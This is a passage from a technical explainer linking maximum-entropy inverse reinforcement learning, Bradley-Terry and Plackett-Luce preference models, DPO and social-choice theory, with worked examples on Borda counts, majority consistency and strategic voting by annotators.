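Many distributions match, however. If drivers average one left turn per trip, perhaps all of them make one, or perhaps half make none and half make two. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which favours no route over another beyond what the match requires. It has the form

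P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f(τ′)) over every route τ′ the driver could have taken. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

The weights that best explain the data are those that make the demonstrated routes most probable. The average log-likelihood of a demonstrated route is θ · f̃ − log Z. When a weight changes slightly, log Z changes at a rate equal to the expected count of that feature, so

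slope = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ), summed over all routes.

The slope of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. If drivers made 0.5 left turns per trip and the current weights predict 0.8, the slope for left turns is −0.3, and the next update lowers the reward for turning left. At the best fit, the slope is zero and the two sets of counts agree. When actions have predictable results, the log-likelihood has a single peak, so following the slope uphill leads to the best fit.

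Listing every route is impossible in a real city, because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead use a backward and a forward pass. The backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each road segment, the total of exp(reward) over all routes from there to the destination. The ratios between these totals give the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of times a driver uses each segment. Multiplying these numbers by each segment's features and summing over segments gives the expected feature counts.

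The formula for P(τ) is exact only when each action has one possible result. If chance also affects the trajectory, a driver may end up somewhere without having wanted to go there. For such cases, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the formula by the probabilities of the chance events. This approximation assumes that chance has little effect on how people behave.

#### The taxi drivers

Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. The researchers discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

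On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.7% for the best rival IRL method and 72.4% for the fastest route. The rival method models each turn as a separate choice, and Ziebart and colleagues give an example of how this goes wrong. Suppose three equally good routes join two places, and the first turn leads either to one of them or to a road that later splits into the other two. A driver who chooses turn by turn takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, while a driver who chooses among whole routes takes each a third of the time.

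The weights also carried over to trips with new destinations, as they should if they describe what drivers want. But the best model matched at least 90% of the route's distance on only 53% of trips. Ziebart and colleagues call the weights a "collective utility function" because they pooled the trips of all 25 drivers, so the weights don't describe any particular driver. RLHF similarly pools the votes of many labellers.

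### Matching features and matching wins

In the Bradley-Terry fit, each response's expected wins equal its actual wins. In maximum-entropy IRL, expected feature counts equal demonstrated ones. Both conditions come from one formula. If a person chooses one option from a choice set C, and f(c) lists the features of option c, then

slope = Σ over all choices [f(chosen option) − Σ P(c) f(c)],

where the inner sum runs over the options in C. For the taxi drivers, C contains all the routes for the trip. For a vote between two responses, C contains just those two. To recover the condition on wins, give every response a feature of its own that is 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The first term then counts the votes the response won, and the second adds up its predicted chances of winning.

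This shared formula is good evidence that RLHF and IRL are the same kind of calculation, but it doesn't show that either one finds a real utility. The maximum-entropy derivation of the Bradley-Terry model doesn't assume a hidden quality behind the votes, and Ziebart and colleagues derive their distribution in the same way. The fitting makes the expected features match the demonstrated ones whatever the drivers' motives were, so the match isn't evidence for a utility. Correct predictions that the fitting doesn't guarantee, such as predictions of routes to new destinations, can be evidence for one.

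### From two options to every trajectory

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to any number of options. The probability that a person picks option i is exp(r_i) divided by the sum of exp(r_j) over all the options. The model treats a ranking as a sequence of picks, first from all K options, then from the remaining K − 1, and so on, and multiplies the probabilities of these picks.

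| What the person does | Choice set | Number of terms in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two outputs | The two outputs | 2 |
| Picks the best of K outputs | The K outputs | K |
| Ranks K outputs | K outputs, then K − 1, and so on | K, then K − 1, and so on |
| Demonstrates a behaviour | Every possible trajectory | Often astronomically many |

In the worked example, the rewards fitted to 90 votes on pairs were ln 4 for response A, ln 2 for B and 0 for C, which correspond to strengths of 4, 2 and 1. If 70 other people each saw all three responses and picked one, the model would predict 40 choices of A, 20 of B and 10 of C. Fitting rewards to those 70 choices would give the same differences, because ln(40/20) = ln(20/10) = ln 2. Maximum-entropy IRL would also find these differences if A, B and C were the only three routes to a destination and 40 drivers took A, 20 took B and 10 took C.

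The example also shows how the hidden-utility view could fail. If the 70 people split 30, 30 and 10, A and B would appear equally good, even though A won two-thirds of the votes when people compared only those two. No single set of rewards would fit both results.

Rankings follow the same rule. The chance of the ranking A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, so the model expects 40 people out of 105 to give it. The full prediction is:

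| Ranking | People out of 105 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 |
| B, A, C | 24 |
| A, C, B | 20 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| B, C, A | 6 |
| C, B, A | 5 |

Two-thirds of people (40 + 20 + 10 = 70) rank A above B, the same share as in the direct comparison.

The agreement becomes less convincing when the choice set is very large. Suppose one good answer has a reward 10 higher than each of a million bad answers. The good answer would win 99.995% of comparisons against any one of them. But exp(10) is only about 22,000, so a person choosing from the full set would pick the good answer about 2% of the time. Real writers do much better. Applying the formula to demonstrations therefore requires assuming larger reward gaps or a smaller choice set. Ziebart and colleagues restricted the taxi drivers' choices to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, which also made the calculation faster and limited routes that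 went in circles.

### Error bounds for each kind of data

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse these cases in one statistical framework. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people choose exactly as the Plackett-Luce model predicts. They ask how far the fitted weights can be from the true ones after n observations. For pairs, they measure error essentially as the typical mistake in the fitted reward gap between two compared responses.

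In simplified form, each bound limits the error, with high probability, to a constant times the quantity in this table.

| Data | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Pairs | √(d/n) |
| Rankings of K options, split into pairs | √(d/n) |
| Rankings of K options, fitted whole | K² √(d/n) |
| Demonstrations | N √(d/n), where N is the largest number of trajectories from any starting point |

In every case, quadrupling the data halves the bound. The omitted constants grow exponentially with the size of the largest possible reward, because nearly unanimous choices give little information about how large the gap in reward is.

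Zhu and colleagues describe the bound for demonstrations as the first of its kind for maximum-entropy IRL, but it is too loose to be useful for language. The bound is proportional to the number of possible texts, which is about 10⁴⁷⁰ for texts of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models write). The actual error may be far smaller than the bound. Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairs could lower it. A demonstration then counts as one vote for the chosen trajectory against each alternative. In the example, the 40, 20 and 10 choices become votes of 40–20 for A over B, 40–10 for A over C and 20–10 for B over C, which give the same reward differences as before.

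#### Whole rankings and split rankings

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The table above appears to favour splitting, since the bound for split rankings does not grow with K. Zhu and colleagues think the difference in bounds comes from a loose analysis of whole rankings. In their direct comparison for large amounts of data, both methods converge to the true reward, but fitting whole rankings has the smaller variance.

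In the three-response example, with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, three independent comparisons would form a cycle (such as A above B, B above C and C above A) 18% of the time. A ranking can never contain a cycle, so a model fitted to the split pairs assigns some probability to results that cannot occur.

Zhu and colleagues tested the two methods in simulations with three features, random true weights and between 10 and 500 rankings. Fitting whole rankings gave smaller errors for rankings of four options, and the advantage was larger for rankings of nine. But the simulated people ranked exactly as the Plackett-Luce model predicts, which favours fitting whole rankings because that method relies on the whole model. Splitting rankings into pairs relies only on the model's predictions for pairs, so it may be more accurate if people rank in some other way. Long rankings are also hard for people to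 make, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven options.

### Behaviour that does not look like a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the model to behaviour where the person isn't given a list of options. Their method needs a choice set and a grounding function, which translates each option into something the robot could do. The probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to exp(β r(ψ(c))), where ψ is the grounding function and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choices are random. As β grows, the person almost always chooses the best option, and each choice shows only that the chosen option's reward was at least as high as the alternatives'.

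Suppose someone switches a robot off as it rolls towards a vase. The choice set is to press the off button or do nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the trajectory in which the robot stops and stays put, and doing nothing to the one it was about to follow. The robot can therefore treat the press as a preference for the first trajectory over the second, and fit a reward to it as it would to any other comparison. Spoken instructions work similarly. The sentence "Do not go over the water" has no defined reward, but it picks out a set of trajectories, and the model uses their average reward.

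Jeon and colleagues illustrate the effect of the choice set with a robot that must reach a goal without crossing or dirtying a rug. Suppose a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, one of them across the rug. Choosing the path that avoids the rug rules out rewards that favour crossing it, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration of a good path is more informative because the person chooses it over many alternatives at once. Some of those alternatives end elsewhere, so the demonstration also rules out rewards that penalise reaching the goal.

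The same feature makes demonstrations risky. A comparison has an explicit choice set, but the observer of a demonstration has to guess the choice set, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can distort the reward. If the cyclist has never heard of a third, excellent route to work, an observer who counts that route among her options will conclude that she dislikes it.

They also justify the exponential formula without relying on errors of perception. If a person is satisfied with a reward that is, on average, slightly below the best available, then the exponential formula has the highest entropy of all the ways of choosing that meet this standard. A lower standard gives a smaller β. This makes the noise more plausible, since people often settle for an option that is good enough. But it also assumes that people have a reward that they come close to maximising. Almost any behaviour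 counts as a noisy choice for some choice set and some grounding function, so the scheme's ability to cover many kinds of behaviour is not much evidence for a hidden utility.

### The reward as a log-probability

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, interpret the fitted reward as a description of a probability distribution. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p* over possible responses and prefers A to B with probability p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)). This is the Bradley-Terry model with probabilities in place of strengths. They prove that the training loss is lowest when the reward equals the logarithm of p* plus a constant, provided that every pair of responses has some chance of being compared.

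In the worked example, p* is 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. Dumoulin and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each response was a number between −10 and 10. The simulated annotator's distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5 and a wider one at 2.5. They drew 32,768 random pairs, simulated the annotator's votes, and trained a small neural network on the labeled pairs. The network's reward closely reproduced both peaks.

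This interpretation brings RLHF even closer to IRL, because p* has the same form as the trajectory distribution in maximum-entropy IRL. The fitted reward describes a hypothetical demonstrator who writes A four times as often as C. An annotator comparing two responses votes as this demonstrator would if limited to writing one of those two. Even an annotator who could not write any of the responses has such a distribution, so p* need not resemble what she would actually write.

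It also suggests a different way to use the reward. A policy that maximises the reward would always write A. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that one could instead skip reinforcement learning and use p* itself as the policy, which would write A four times in seven.

### How DPO reads a reward off a policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023, also does without a separate reward model. Ordinary RLHF trains a policy to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Call the weight of the penalty α (papers on DPO usually write β). For each prompt, the best possible policy π has a known form:

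π(y) = π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/α) / Z,

where π_start(y) is the starting model's probability of response y and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives

r(y) = α log(π(y) / π_start(y)) + α log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. An engineer can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with α log(π(y) / π_start(y)) and train the policy directly on the votes. A vote for one response over another raises the first response's probability, relative to the starting model, and lowers the second's.

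The starting model is essential to this calculation. Suppose it favours the worst of the three responses, and α = 1.

| Response | Starting probability | Probability after ideal training | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/3 | 0.85 |
| B | 2/7 | 1/3 | 0.15 |
| C | 4/7 | 1/3 | −0.54 |

The reward can be recovered from how the trained policy differs from the starting model. The last column falls by 0.69, or ln 2, at each step, exactly as in the original fit. The trained policy's probabilities alone don't show any preference, because it writes each response equally often.

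The penalty weight α determines how far the trained policy moves from the starting model. If the starting model wrote all three responses equally often, a policy trained with α = 1 would write them in the annotator's 4:2:1 ratio, and one trained with α = 0.1 would write A about 1,000 times as often as B.

The starting model also makes the enormous choice set more manageable. A pretrained language model gives almost no probability to gibberish, so the policy in effect chooses among texts that were already plausible. A million bad answers therefore need not have more total probability than one good one.

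However, the reward that DPO derives from a policy isn't necessarily one that anybody holds. For any policy that gives probability only to texts the starting model could write, even a badly trained one, the log ratio defines a reward under which that policy is optimal. The derivation shows that a policy can represent a reward, but any connection between that reward and what people want has to come from the votes.

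### Language-model training as IRL

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, make the broadest case for treating language-model training as IRL. They describe writing as a sequence of decisions in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action adds that token to the text. Only the reward is unknown, and inferring it from data about human behaviour is the problem IRL addresses.

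Text generation fits the assumptions of maximum-entropy IRL better than most physical tasks do. Appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the trajectory formula needs no correction for random transitions. Engineers can also generate as many trajectories as their computing budget allows, without running a robot or driving a car.

Under this description, training a model to copy example answers is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of learning from demonstrations. It imitates the expert without learning a reward. Its known weakness is that small errors accumulate, because a learner that makes a mistake reaches a state the expert never visited, where it is likely to make another. Sun and van der Schaar cite a 2011 result by Ross and co-authors that the number of mistakes over T steps can grow with T² for behaviour cloning, but only with T if the expert also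 labels the situations the learner reaches. The Pong policies with very long rallies had a similar problem, because Christiano and colleagues had collected all the comparisons before the policy improved.

Demonstrations can also produce a reward model without any human comparisons. In one method that Sun and van der Schaar describe, a classifier learns to tell the demonstrators' answers from the policy's. An answer's reward is the classifier's log-odds that it came from a demonstrator. The method trains the policy to raise this reward, then retrains the classifier on the new answers.

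Sun and van der Schaar classify both RLHF and DPO as IRL methods because both infer underlying objectives from human feedback. But their table of problem settings lists preference-based reinforcement learning separately from IRL, because it learns from preferences instead of demonstrations. Whether RLHF is IRL depends partly on the definition. RLHF qualifies if IRL means inferring a reward from observed behaviour, since a vote is behaviour, but it is only closely related to IRL if the reward must be inferred from demonstrations.

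### How a labeller differs from a demonstrator

Someone who infers a taxi driver's preferences from her routes has only the choices she happens to make. In RLHF, engineers request each comparison and decide which options to show, so they can test explanations that ordinary behaviour doesn't distinguish. For example, a cyclist who takes a flat route past a bakery instead of a hilly one may like the bakery or dislike the hill. An observer would have to wait for circumstances to change, such as the bakery closing, to find out whether the bakery matters to her. Someone who can ask her questions can have her compare two flat routes, only one of which passes the bakery.

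The engineers also know the choice set, because they built it. The sum in the Bradley-Terry formula has two terms, and computing it doesn't require planning or working out which trajectories were possible. For demonstrations, the sum covers every trajectory the person might have produced, so the observer must guess which trajectories to include and find a way to calculate or approximate the sum.

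Labellers judge behaviour they did not produce. Sun and van der Schaar argue that annotators are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one, and that models trained on preference data can therefore surpass the people who supply it. A clumsy demonstration reflects limited skill as well as the demonstrator's goals. A vote avoids that problem but depends on the labeller's ability to judge. The labeller also usually has little at stake when choosing between summaries of a stranger's post, whereas a driver who picks a slow route loses time.

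In maximum-entropy IRL, the fitted model is itself a policy, and matching the demonstrator's features ensures that it earns as much reward as she did, if her reward depends only on those features. By contrast, a model fitted to comparisons reproduces the features of the responses people chose from the pairs they saw, but gives no similar guarantee about the new responses a policy finds by maximising the fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend pessimistic policy training, which discounts responses unlike those in the data.

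## The view that the fitted reward is the result of a vote

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, contrast two questions a user might ask a chatbot. "Which smartphone company is the biggest?" has a correct answer, so when labellers disagree, some of them are mistaken. "Which company is the best for making phones?" has no correct answer, and people who care about different features will disagree however carefully they judge. The hidden-utility view fits the first question well. For the second, no single utility underlies the votes, but a Bradley-Terry fit still gives each response one reward.

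Social choice theory studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision, and voting rules are its best-known subject. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that learning a reward from human comparisons largely belongs to this field. The method combines many people's votes into one ranking of the responses, and where people disagree, the loss function determines whose preference the ranking follows. Any procedure like that is a voting rule, even though engineers may think of the loss function as a way to average out errors, so it makes sense to ask which voting rule it is.

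The voters can be different goals as well as different people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model does not receive, such as the annotator's identity or the instruction she was following. Anthropic's early dataset mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, so the two goals in effect vote against each other.

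### The Borda theorem

The Borda count is a voting rule from the 18th century. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and zero to her third. A candidate's points equal the number of votes it would win if every voter compared every pair, since a first choice beats two rivals and a second choice beats one. For a response, the Borda count is the average probability that it is preferred to another response, which ranks responses in the same order as points would.

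Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda counts. The theorem requires that engineers pick pairs uniformly at random, collect unlimited votes and fit a separate reward to each response. The fit must also have a finite solution, which a penalty on large rewards guarantees. The theorem holds even if people do not choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

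Most of the proof is already contained in the condition that each response's expected wins equal its actual wins. With the same number of votes on every pair, a response's actual wins are proportional to its Borda count. Its expected wins depend on its reward r through

f(r) = Σ_j σ(r − r_j), summed over all responses j.

The sum includes the response's comparison with itself, which adds ½ for every response and makes f the same function for all of them. Since f rises with r, a response with more wins has a higher reward. A penalty on squared rewards adds a multiple of r to f, so f still rises with r and the order of the responses doesn't change.

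The result is older than RLHF. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the key equation to Zermelo and credit Anderson and co-authors with the closest earlier statement of the theorem.

If people do choose as the model assumes, the theorem changes little, because a response with higher utility is also more likely to be chosen over any given alternative. The theorem matters when the assumption fails, as in a case that Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 has a utility equal to its number for everyone. An option a above 0.8 has a utility of 2a for half the people and 0 for the rest, so its average utility is still a. Option 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than option 0.7, but its Borda count is only about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for option 0.7. The fitted rewards closely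 followed the Borda count and departed from average utility.

### A majority winner that comes second

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. In pairwise votes, A beats both B and C 60–40, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that wins a majority against every other. If 100 people with these preferences vote on every pair, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

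| Pair | Actual votes | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60–40 | 42–58 |
| A and C | 60–40 | 78–22 |
| B and C | 100–0 | 82–18 |

The model predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do. More data would not help, because the fit already uses the population's true shares. The fit matches each option's total wins, which are 120 for A, 140 for B and 40 for C. B has the most wins because everyone prefers it to C.

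Training can turn this modest lead into a large one. If the starting model produces all three responses equally often and the penalty for moving away from it has weight 0.1, the best policy produces B more than twenty times as often as A. Without the penalty, it always produces B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) equates unpenalised RLHF with the rule that always picks the option with the highest Borda count, and proposes alignment in proportion to the population instead.

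Choosing B isn't obviously a mistake, because 40% of people put A last and nobody puts B last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a five-person version of this example, in which three people put blue first but red wins on the Borda count by 7 points to 6, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly accepted responses over those backed by a narrow majority. The usual complaint is that it rewards blandness, since a distinctive answer that some people love and others hate will score below one that nobody minds. Whether that is a fault depends on the product. The Borda count may suit a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer to a political question better than one that writes poems.

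### How the choice of pairs decides the winner

The theorem assumes that engineers ask about every pair equally often. If they don't, the order can change even though nobody changes their mind.

Suppose people vote on A and B k times as often as on each other pair. For every vote on each other pair, A wins 0.6k + 0.6 votes in total and B wins 0.4k + 1. If A and B have equal rewards, their expected wins are equal, so their actual wins must be equal too. This happens only when k = 2. When k is greater than 2, A has the higher reward.

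| How often people vote on A and B | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as on each other pair | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Four times as often | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0 |

Halpern and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that covers many such cases. If engineers draw both responses in each pair from some distribution, the fit ranks responses by their chance of beating a random draw from it. In the example, B ranks above A if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and below A if C makes up less. In RLHF, the draws often come from the policy itself. If a policy writes C a third of the time at first and almost never later, a fit to its early data would therefore rank B above A, and a fit to its later data would reverse that order.

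Near-copies have a similar effect. Suppose three paraphrases of B are added to the original three responses, and people split evenly between any two versions of B. With equal votes on every pair, A still wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A, 50% against each paraphrase and 100% against C, an average of 58%, so it loses the lead it held before the paraphrases were added. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which tend to produce one answer in many wordings. Engineers can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) write in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss, which Procaccia and co-authors proposed in 2025, can make the fit robust to such copies.

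The choice of labels also changes the rule. If engineers replace the votes with majority labels, A beats both rivals, B beats only C, and a fit with a penalty on large rewards puts A first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat by majority. Majority labelling reverses the order of the top two responses here, even though it can look like routine data cleaning. Training on individual votes keeps the Borda order on average, because the expected loss is the same as for vote shares.

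### Borda count and average utility

Many people would say that the ideal reward is each response's average utility across the population. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions to show how far a reward fitted to votes can be from this average. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The fitted reward therefore favours leaving it out, although low-income students depend on the information. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users each lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% each gain 20. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2, but 80% of users vote against it.

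This looks like a conflict between the majority and a minority with more at stake. But the fit can disagree with average utility even when the majority agrees with it on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with three options, called X, Y and Z here:

| Option | Utility | Average utility | Average share of votes against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
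| Y | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

X beats Y and Z by 60–40, and Y beats Z by 90–10. Majorities and averages both give the order X, Y, Z, but the fitted reward puts Y first because of its big win over Z.

They also give an identity that explains the difference. A response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. In the 60/40 example, B is in the middle for 60% of people and at the top for 40%, so its average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. Percentiles don't measure how much a person cares, so someone's top-ranked response counts the same whether it changes her life or she only mildly prefers it to the others. This hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous.

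No other way of processing the same votes would recover average utility in general. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, a second response is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In another population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50, so a method that uses only votes must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for at least one of them. Recovering the average requires other information, such as reliable ratings of how much each person cares.

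The two orders agree when people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one, under a mild extra condition. This assumption is plausible if the disagreement comes from careless reading, but it fails in the Pell Grant example, where opinions about one kind of content vary far more than opinions about the rest. To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which fits a range of rewards to each response.

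### Why annotators may gain by misreporting

The people in the 60% group prefer A, but B wins. They can make A win by voting dishonestly on a pair that doesn't include A. Each time one of them votes for C over B, B loses a win and C gains one. If 21 of the 60 do so, A has 120 wins, B has 119 and C has 61. The other 40 can't retaliate in the same way, because they already rank A last and B first. The dishonest votes also make the data wrong about B and C, the only pair on which everybody agreed.

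Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can give voters an incentive to misreport their preferences. It is unclear how much this matters for RLHF. A contractor who compares summaries of strangers' posts has little reason to care which one wins and doesn't know how others will vote. The risk is probably larger when a company collects votes from its users, or from the public on political questions, because a group could coordinate its votes.

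Park and colleagues study this incentive in a setting where labellers report a probability for each answer. In their example, one labeller believes two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and all the others report 0.2 and 0.8. The pooling rule takes the lowest probability reported for each answer and rescales these values to sum to one. If the first labeller reports her true opinion, the lowest values are 0.2 and 0.4, and the pooled result is 1/3 and 2/3. But if she reports 13/15 and 2/15, the lowest values are 0.2 and 2/15, and the pooled result is 0.6 and 0.4, which matches her true opinion.

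Their remedy, adapted from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism in auction theory, is to charge each labeller for the harm her report does to the others. The pooled opinion is the one with the smallest total distance from all the reports. A labeller's charge is the total distance of the others' reports from this opinion, minus what that total would be if her report were left out of the pooling.

An example shows why it is then in a person's interest to be honest. Suppose four people give an answer a probability of 0.2, and a fifth person's true opinion is 0.6. Distance is measured as squared difference, so the pooled opinion is the average.

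| Fifth person's report | Pooled opinion | Her distance from it | Her charge | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.28 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.128 |
| 1.0 (exaggerated) | 0.36 | 0.058 | 0.102 | 0.160 |

Without the charge, a labeller would exaggerate to bring the pooled opinion closer to hers. With it, her total cost is the combined distance of her true opinion and the others' reports from the pooled opinion, minus an amount she cannot affect. The pooling rule minimises that combined distance if she reports honestly. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is therefore her best choice whatever the others report, and that the result maximises the labellers' total welfare.

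They suggest that a government could impose the charges through taxes, or that a company could deduct them from labellers' pay. Either would have to convert the distance between opinions into money, and the proof assumes this conversion is accurate. The method also needs several people's opinions on the same question, but most large datasets have only one vote per pair. The paper's experiments test personalised and pooled reward models but not the charges.

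### Which axioms the fit fails

Social choice theorists usually judge a voting rule by axioms, conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Ge and colleagues test reward fitting against two of them. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fit to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can express it.

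When each response's reward can be set independently, the Bradley-Terry fit meets the Pareto condition, because a response that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda count. It fails majority consistency, as the 60/40 example shows. But real reward models can't set each response's reward independently, so Ge and colleagues assume that each reward is a weighted sum of the response's features, and that each voter ranks responses by her own weighted sum of those features. They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit then fails both conditions, even when every voter supplies a full ranking. The same is true of any fit whose loss belongs to a broad class of convex functions, which includes the hinge and exponential losses.

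Their counterexample uses three responses, called D, E and F here, and a near-copy of each. In one version, two-thirds of voters weight the two features (1, 1), and one-third weight them (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| Copy of D | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.93 |
| E | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
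| Copy of E | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.47 |
| Copy of F | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |
| F | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every voter prefers the copy of F to F, but the fit ranks F higher. The fitted weights are about (0.46, 0.02), mostly because of the votes among D, E and F, whose features differ widely. Those votes favour a positive weight on the first feature and almost none on the second. F and its copy are so similar that the loss on that pair is close to 0.69 whichever way the fit ranks them, so the pair has almost no influence on the weights. The table lists the responses in the majority's order, which weights of (1, 1) would reproduce, so the fit also violates majority consistency.

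Hollender and Kraiczy compare the weights to a limited budget. When voters disagree about a pair, large reward gaps on it are penalized, so the fit can't satisfy every comparison by making all the weights larger. It gives priority to pairs that are common or far apart.

Replacing votes with majority labels restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that if a rule for these weighted-sum rewards uses only the majority result on each pair, it can rank a response below one that every voter likes less.

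They propose a replacement called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that could come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that beats the most rivals by majority. It fills each later place in the same way. The result meets both axioms. Any response that a majority of voters put first also comes first in the result, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. A computer can find the ranking by solving a manageable number of small linear programs.

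Applying the rule requires knowing which pairs the voters agree on unanimously and which response the majority prefers in the others. One vote per pair can't show either, so Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from samples or from a model of each voter. The rule also determines only the order of the responses. A policy trained with a penalty depends on the size of the reward gaps as well, and many different gaps fit the same order.

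### How much the axioms matter

Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not claim to outperform existing methods. A defender of ordinary reward models could add that the failure in the table is tiny. A policy trained on those rewards with a penalty weight of 1 would favour F over its copy by about 0.4%. Each voter loses only 0.01 by getting F, but a mistake of this size violates an axiom just as a serious one does.

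*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring such failures by the smallest slack that lets the rewards satisfy the axioms. Slack is the amount by which each response's reward may depart from the weighted sum. In the table, raising the reward of F's copy by just over 0.004 would be enough.

Unanimity is also rare among large groups of people. Hollender and Kraiczy think the Pareto condition matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where an AI system uses such principles to compare responses. A reward model is hard to defend if it prefers a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than the alternative.

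The Pareto condition can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. However, their counterexample for polynomials of degree d needs d(d + 1) + 2 carefully placed responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They show that each model fails on some dataset, but they don't estimate how often this would happen with real data.

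Changing the data works better. If comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the distance between the two responses is the same in every pair, a weighted-sum reward meets the Pareto condition under some further assumptions, though it can still fail majority consistency. Real comparisons are much less even than this, but the result gives engineers a reason to add the kinds of comparisons that are scarce in their data.

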